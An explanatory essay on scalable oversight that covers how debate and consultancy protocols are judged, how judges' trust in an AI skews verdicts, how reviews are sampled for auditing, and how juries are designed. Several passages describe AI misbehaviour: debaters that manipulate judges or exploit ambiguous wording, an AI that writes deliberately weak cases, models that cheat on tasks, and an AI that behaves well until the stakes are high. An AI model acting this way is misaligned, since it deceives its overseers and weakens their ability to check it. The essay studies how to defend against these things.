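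AI judges are cheaper than human judges but need other precautions. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that a strong judge, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the two answers. Their debate experiment also shows why researchers should keep the judge's raw replies. When the software couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and nobody can tell how often that happened. Some pairs of models seemed to gain 30 percentage points from debating, but part of that gain may come from these misrecorded votes.

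### Separating sensitivity from criterion

Let H be the share of true claims that judges accept and F the share of false ones. The usual measures of sensitivity and criterion are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

where z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. A judge who can't tell true claims from false ones has a d′ of 0. A negative c means that the judge leans towards accepting claims, and a positive c towards rejecting them. (If H or F is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite, so researchers usually add half a verdict to each count.)

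These measures are more informative about the COVID-19 consultancies than the accuracy scores were. Mainstream judges sided with 86% of right consultants and 71% of wrong ones, which gives d′ = 0.53 and c = −0.82. Sceptics sided with 82% of right consultants and 53% of wrong ones, which gives d′ = 0.84 and c = −0.50. The sceptics were less ready to agree and also somewhat better at telling right consultants from wrong ones, so a difference in trust alone would not fully explain their higher accuracy.

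Suppose that, among judges who have been through the test, the trusting group accepts 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, while the suspicious group accepts 40% of true claims and 10% of false ones.

| Judges | d′ | c | Score when 50% of claims are true | Score when 90% are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 1.03 | −0.77 | 65% | 85% |
| Suspicious | 1.03 | +0.77 | 65% | 45% |

When half the claims are true, the two groups of judges are equally accurate, but the trusting judges accept six times as many false claims as the other group. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would therefore wrongly conclude that telling judges about the AI's honesty had made no difference. When most claims are true, the groups' accuracy differs by 40 points. Even with evenly split claims, both groups score lower than unbiased judges with the same sensitivity, who would accept about 70% of true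 claims and 30% of false ones, and score 70%.

A lean is a mistake only if it differs from the one the situation calls for. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the criterion that gives the most correct verdicts is

c = −ln(odds that a claim is true)/d′.

The criterion that maximizes judges' accuracy is 0 when true and false claims are equally likely. When 90% of claims are true, judges with a d′ of 1.03 should use a criterion of about −2.1, and so accept 99.6% of true claims and 95% of false ones. They would be right 90% of the time, but training an AI on their verdicts would barely favor true claims over false ones.

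### Scoring a protocol by what it pays for truth

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes an extreme case of this problem, a protocol called OpenTrust in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, chose the right answer to over 90% of a sample of school maths questions, so OpenTrust would score over 90% there without any oversight.

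They propose scoring protocols by the agent score difference, which is the reward the AI gets for arguing for the true answer minus the reward it would get for arguing for the false one. With logarithmic rewards,

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false),

where p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the AI has argued for that one instead. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from two separate sessions. OpenTrust scores log 1 − log 1 = 0.

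The choice of reward changes how trust affects this score. Suppose trusting judges give 0.9 to true answers and 0.6 to false ones, and suspicious judges give 0.4 and 0.1. The logarithmic scores are 0.41 for the trusting judges and 1.39 for the suspicious ones, so the suspicious judges seem to provide a much stronger incentive. For their experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues preferred a squared-error version, which in their formulation equals twice the difference between the two probabilities. Both groups then score 0.6. A designer should compute the score with the reward that training will use, and report the criterion next to it.

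In a small trial, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested protocols on 100 school maths questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as the arguers. The four forms of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 on the squared-error version of the measure, which has a maximum of 2. Rewarding the AI for agreeing with what the judge already thought scored 1.24, and letting the judge read one argument scored 1.23. Consultancy, in which the judge could also ask questions, scored only 0.28 to 0.37.

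They suggest that questioning the consultant left the judge open to manipulation. The instructions for asking questions warned that the consultant "might not be truthful or honest", but the judge in the one-argument protocol got no such warning. The two protocols therefore differed in both format and what the judge had reason to believe about the AI, though the warning clearly did not protect the judge.

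The measure has two limits that matter for an honesty prior. First, the experimenter has to tell a model to argue for the false answer, so the score describes obedient models pretending to be dishonest. Second, the score is an average. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge could cause a disaster, so they suggest also looking at the questions with the worst scores. In a study of trust, those would be the questions on which the judge has only the AI's word.

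### What the judge ought to believe

When a coin toss assigns the sides, the right prior is 50%. If the AI chooses its answer instead, the right prior is the rate at which that model chooses true answers to similar questions under its current incentives.

Taking priors from published figures on model behaviour can lead the engineer to ignore the check. Suppose a safety test found that one model cheats on 1% of its tasks and another on 60%. If she treated these as rates of lying, her prior for honesty would be 99% for the first model and 40% for the second. A flaw found by the 80/20 check would lower the 99% only to 96%, so she would accept whatever the first model told her. With the second model, she would follow the check.

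But cheating rates don't measure lying in debate, because an agent can cheat on a task without making any false statement, and a model that never cheats can still argue sincerely for a wrong answer. The rates also depend on how much the tasks tempt a model to cheat, while a debater faces an opponent who gains by exposing its lies. Still, a large gap between two models' rates would be a good reason for an overseer not to apply an opinion of "AI" formed from one model to the other. To measure lying in this protocol, the overseer has to check some of the past claims made in it.

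### Assigning sides and hiding preferences

A judge's trust can affect her verdict by setting her starting odds, changing how much weight she gives to statements she can't verify, and making her check more or less carefully. Designers can usually deal with the starting odds before anyone argues.

Assigning sides at random removes the AI's side as a source of bias, because the AI no longer chooses which claim to defend. The judge has to know that the assignment is random, or she may trust the AI as much as she has learned to in everyday use. But she loses the information in the AI's choice, which is a lot when a model chooses correctly 84% of the time. Random assignment can also make debate look better than it should in comparisons with consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that showing debate beats consultancy with assigned sides amounts to showing that always hearing both sides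 beats hearing only the wrong side half the time.

The toss doesn't help if the judge knows or guesses which answer the model prefers, so the designer also has to hide the model's direct answer. That means keeping judges from asking the model the question themselves, which is hard to enforce with a public model. The transcripts can also reveal the preference, because debaters may write more slowly or quote less when they defend an answer they think is false. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research problems, notes that people judge how far to trust experts by tone, confidence and crispness even when they know nothing about the subject.

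A designer can measure this leak by removing the evidence from some transcripts and asking people which side the model prefers. If they guess correctly 60% of the time and the model's preferred answer is right 84% of the time, they name the right side 57% of the time (0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.16), which barely changes the starting odds. If they guess correctly 90% of the time, they name the right side 77% of the time, and a judge who trusts the model recovers most of her old starting odds. Having another model rewrite both speeches in one style should reduce the leak, but it may also change the speeches' meaning.

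Symmetric roles stop the judge from favouring the proposer over the critic, or the first speaker over the second. Both debaters answer at the same time, with the same length limits. The evidence that simultaneous speeches help is mixed. Carro and colleagues used them to avoid a known bias towards the second speaker, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no significant difference between simultaneous and sequential debate. The second study used simple questions and an AI judge, though.

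Even when debaters give their speeches simultaneously, one speech has to come first on the page. An AI judge can read the debate in both orders, and the designer can discard the verdict if it changes. This doubles the amount of judging, and it requires two judges if they are human, because a person would remember the first reading. Swapping the order also can't detect whether a judge trusts a debater because of their style, since each speech has the same style in either position.

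### Limiting what the judge has to take on trust

A judge can avoid giving weight to unverified statements by crediting a claim only when she can trace it to a verified quotation, a test she can run or a step she can follow. The best evidence for this rule is Khan and colleagues' finding that a model judge did better with quotations alone than with arguments alone. The rule also fits Irving's proposal to let a critic overwrite a fraction of human answers.

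Under the rule, true claims fail when their support is too long or technical for the judge to check, and a debater can still mislead her by quoting selectively. The rule also depends on claims having a fixed meaning. In OpenAI's early experiments, Barnes and Christiano found that debaters could win by using ambiguous language and later choosing the meaning that suited them. They addressed this with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which meaning it would need. UK AISI points out that recent experiments with people, such as Michael and colleagues', have not used cross-examination, and that human debaters can't fully imitate it because nobody can restore a person's earlier state of mind.

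Trust can still affect how carefully the judge checks. A designer can insert known faults into some transcripts and record how many each judge finds. If judges who trust the AI more find fewer, the designer should require a check before accepting a verdict, or have a program do the check.

An overseer who has only one AI can instead have it write the best case for each answer before it tells her which one it prefers. This makes her less likely to be swayed by a single fluent argument, and it gives her objections to look up that she might not have thought of. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people who read both cases moved less towards the model's answer but did not score significantly better. They talked to the model after reading the cases, which reintroduced its preference.

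Reading two cases takes twice as long as reading one, and it makes settled questions look open. An AI can also write a weak case for the answer it wants the judge to reject. No opponent improves that case, so this remedy works worst with the dishonest AI it is supposed to guard against. A designer can check for this by testing judges on pairs of cases where the AI's preferred answer is false. If judges reject the true answer more often when this AI writes the case for it than when a separate AI does, the first AI is deliberately writing a weak case.

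### Feedback on past verdicts

The remedies so far limit the influence of a wrong honesty prior, while feedback can correct the prior itself. The students in Jones and colleagues' study became much less willing to follow a bad adviser when they learned the right answers, but no less willing when they didn't. Feedback mainly changed their criterion, meaning how readily they accepted advice. It should therefore give judges a better idea of how often the AI is right, but it can't be counted on to teach them to spot the AI's errors.

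The quality of the feedback depends on which verdicts are checked. Overseers tend to check the claims that looked suspicious, which makes an AI seem less honest than it is. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes a procedure that avoids this. An auditor that takes few resources to run, and may itself be an AI, flags the answers it thinks are wrong. A judge that takes more resources reviews every flagged answer, and also reviews each unflagged answer with some fixed probability. Neither the answering AI nor the auditor knows which unflagged answers will be reviewed, so neither can give false answers only where they will escape review.

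Suppose an AI makes 1,000 claims. The auditor flags 100, and review finds 60 of them false. The engineer also reviews a random tenth of the other 900 and finds 9 of those 90 false. Each of those 9 represents ten claims, so she should estimate that 60 + 90 = 150 of the 1,000 are false, an accuracy of 85%. If she counted only the claims she had reviewed, she would find 69 of 190 false and put the AI's accuracy at 64%. A judge who started from one of these figures when the other was correct could do serious harm.

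The 85% is uncertain because the random sample contained only 9 false claims. The share of false claims among the unflagged ones could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%, which puts the AI's overall accuracy between 78% and 89%. Reviewing more claims would narrow this range, but checking whether a claim is true takes a lot of work and may be impossible for the hardest claims. An AI that behaves well until the stakes are high would also pass every review of its ordinary work.

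UK AISI warns that auditors may struggle to stay alert to rare failures when nearly all the work they see is fine, and lists this as an open problem. Accurate feedback about an honest AI would be mostly favourable, so it could make judges less careful in the same way. Planted errors would also help with this, as long as the overseer excludes them when she estimates the AI's honesty.

### When a jury helps

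If each juror is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century. A majority of seven independent jurors who are each right 60% of the time is right 71% of the time. If a misleading claim lowers each juror's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 29% of the time, and adding more jurors lowers its accuracy further.

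In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to debate. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, they show that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that diverse juries might reduce the danger. They also warn that if most jurors share a bias, a larger jury won't correct the error. In their view, the jury's performance on the worst claims a debater can steer it to matters most, and an average over ordinary questions won't reveal it.

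The judges from the worked case show how much a panel can benefit from mixing levels of trust. Suppose the panel has one trusting judge, one suspicious judge and one who leans neither way, all with the same sensitivity, and that their remaining errors are independent.

| Jury of three | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Score when 50% of claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three trusting judges | 97% | 65% | 66% |
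| Three suspicious judges | 35% | 3% | 66% |
| One trusting, one suspicious, one with no lean | 77% | 23% | 77% |

Voting strengthens each uniform jury's bias and barely improves its score. In the mixed jury, the trusting and suspicious judges' votes often cancel out, so the third judge decides. To get the mixed jury's gain, a designer needs judges who disagree about the AI, and can't find them by recruiting more people from the same team.

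AI jurors mostly share their errors. *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance of a panel's average error as

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K,

where K is the number of jurors, ε each juror's error rate and ρ the correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0, five jurors reduce the variance to a fifth. With ρ = 0.95, they reduce it by only 4%. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated answers from the same Qwen3 model on one test, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Going from one juror to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 46% to 48%.

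Mixing models in a jury seems to help only a little. The best three-model jury in *SLMJury* was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge 89.55%. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), researchers gave three stronger language models 83 cases that one judge had confidently gotten wrong. The median of their verdicts was the same wrong answer in 82 cases. None of these studies measured trust in a debater, but jurors with similar training may well share that trust too.

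A jury could also give confident jurors more votes, which UK AISI lists as an open question. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, human juries were most accurate when votes were weighted this way. People were right 61% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. But if the AI is dishonest, trusting it makes a judge both wrong and confident, and weighting by confidence would give the most trusting jurors the most votes.

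Unanimity is somewhat suspect for the same reason. *When Consensus Acquits* studies collective verdicts when something may have compromised the judges. Its example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Suppose seven jurors are each right 70% of the time, independently, except that in one case in 20 the AI argues in a way that persuades all seven whether or not its claim is true. A vote of six to one in favour is then 69 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, but a vote of seven to none is only 2.6 times as probable. Someone who started at even odds would be justified in being 99% confident in the claim after the six-to-one vote, but only 72% confident after the unanimous one.

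Each extra juror adds to the time spent on a verdict, so a designer will want small juries. The designer can use the honesty priors recorded at the start of the test to choose members. Three people with widely different priors protect better against misplaced trust than seven who share the same high prior, provided they vote before they talk to one another.
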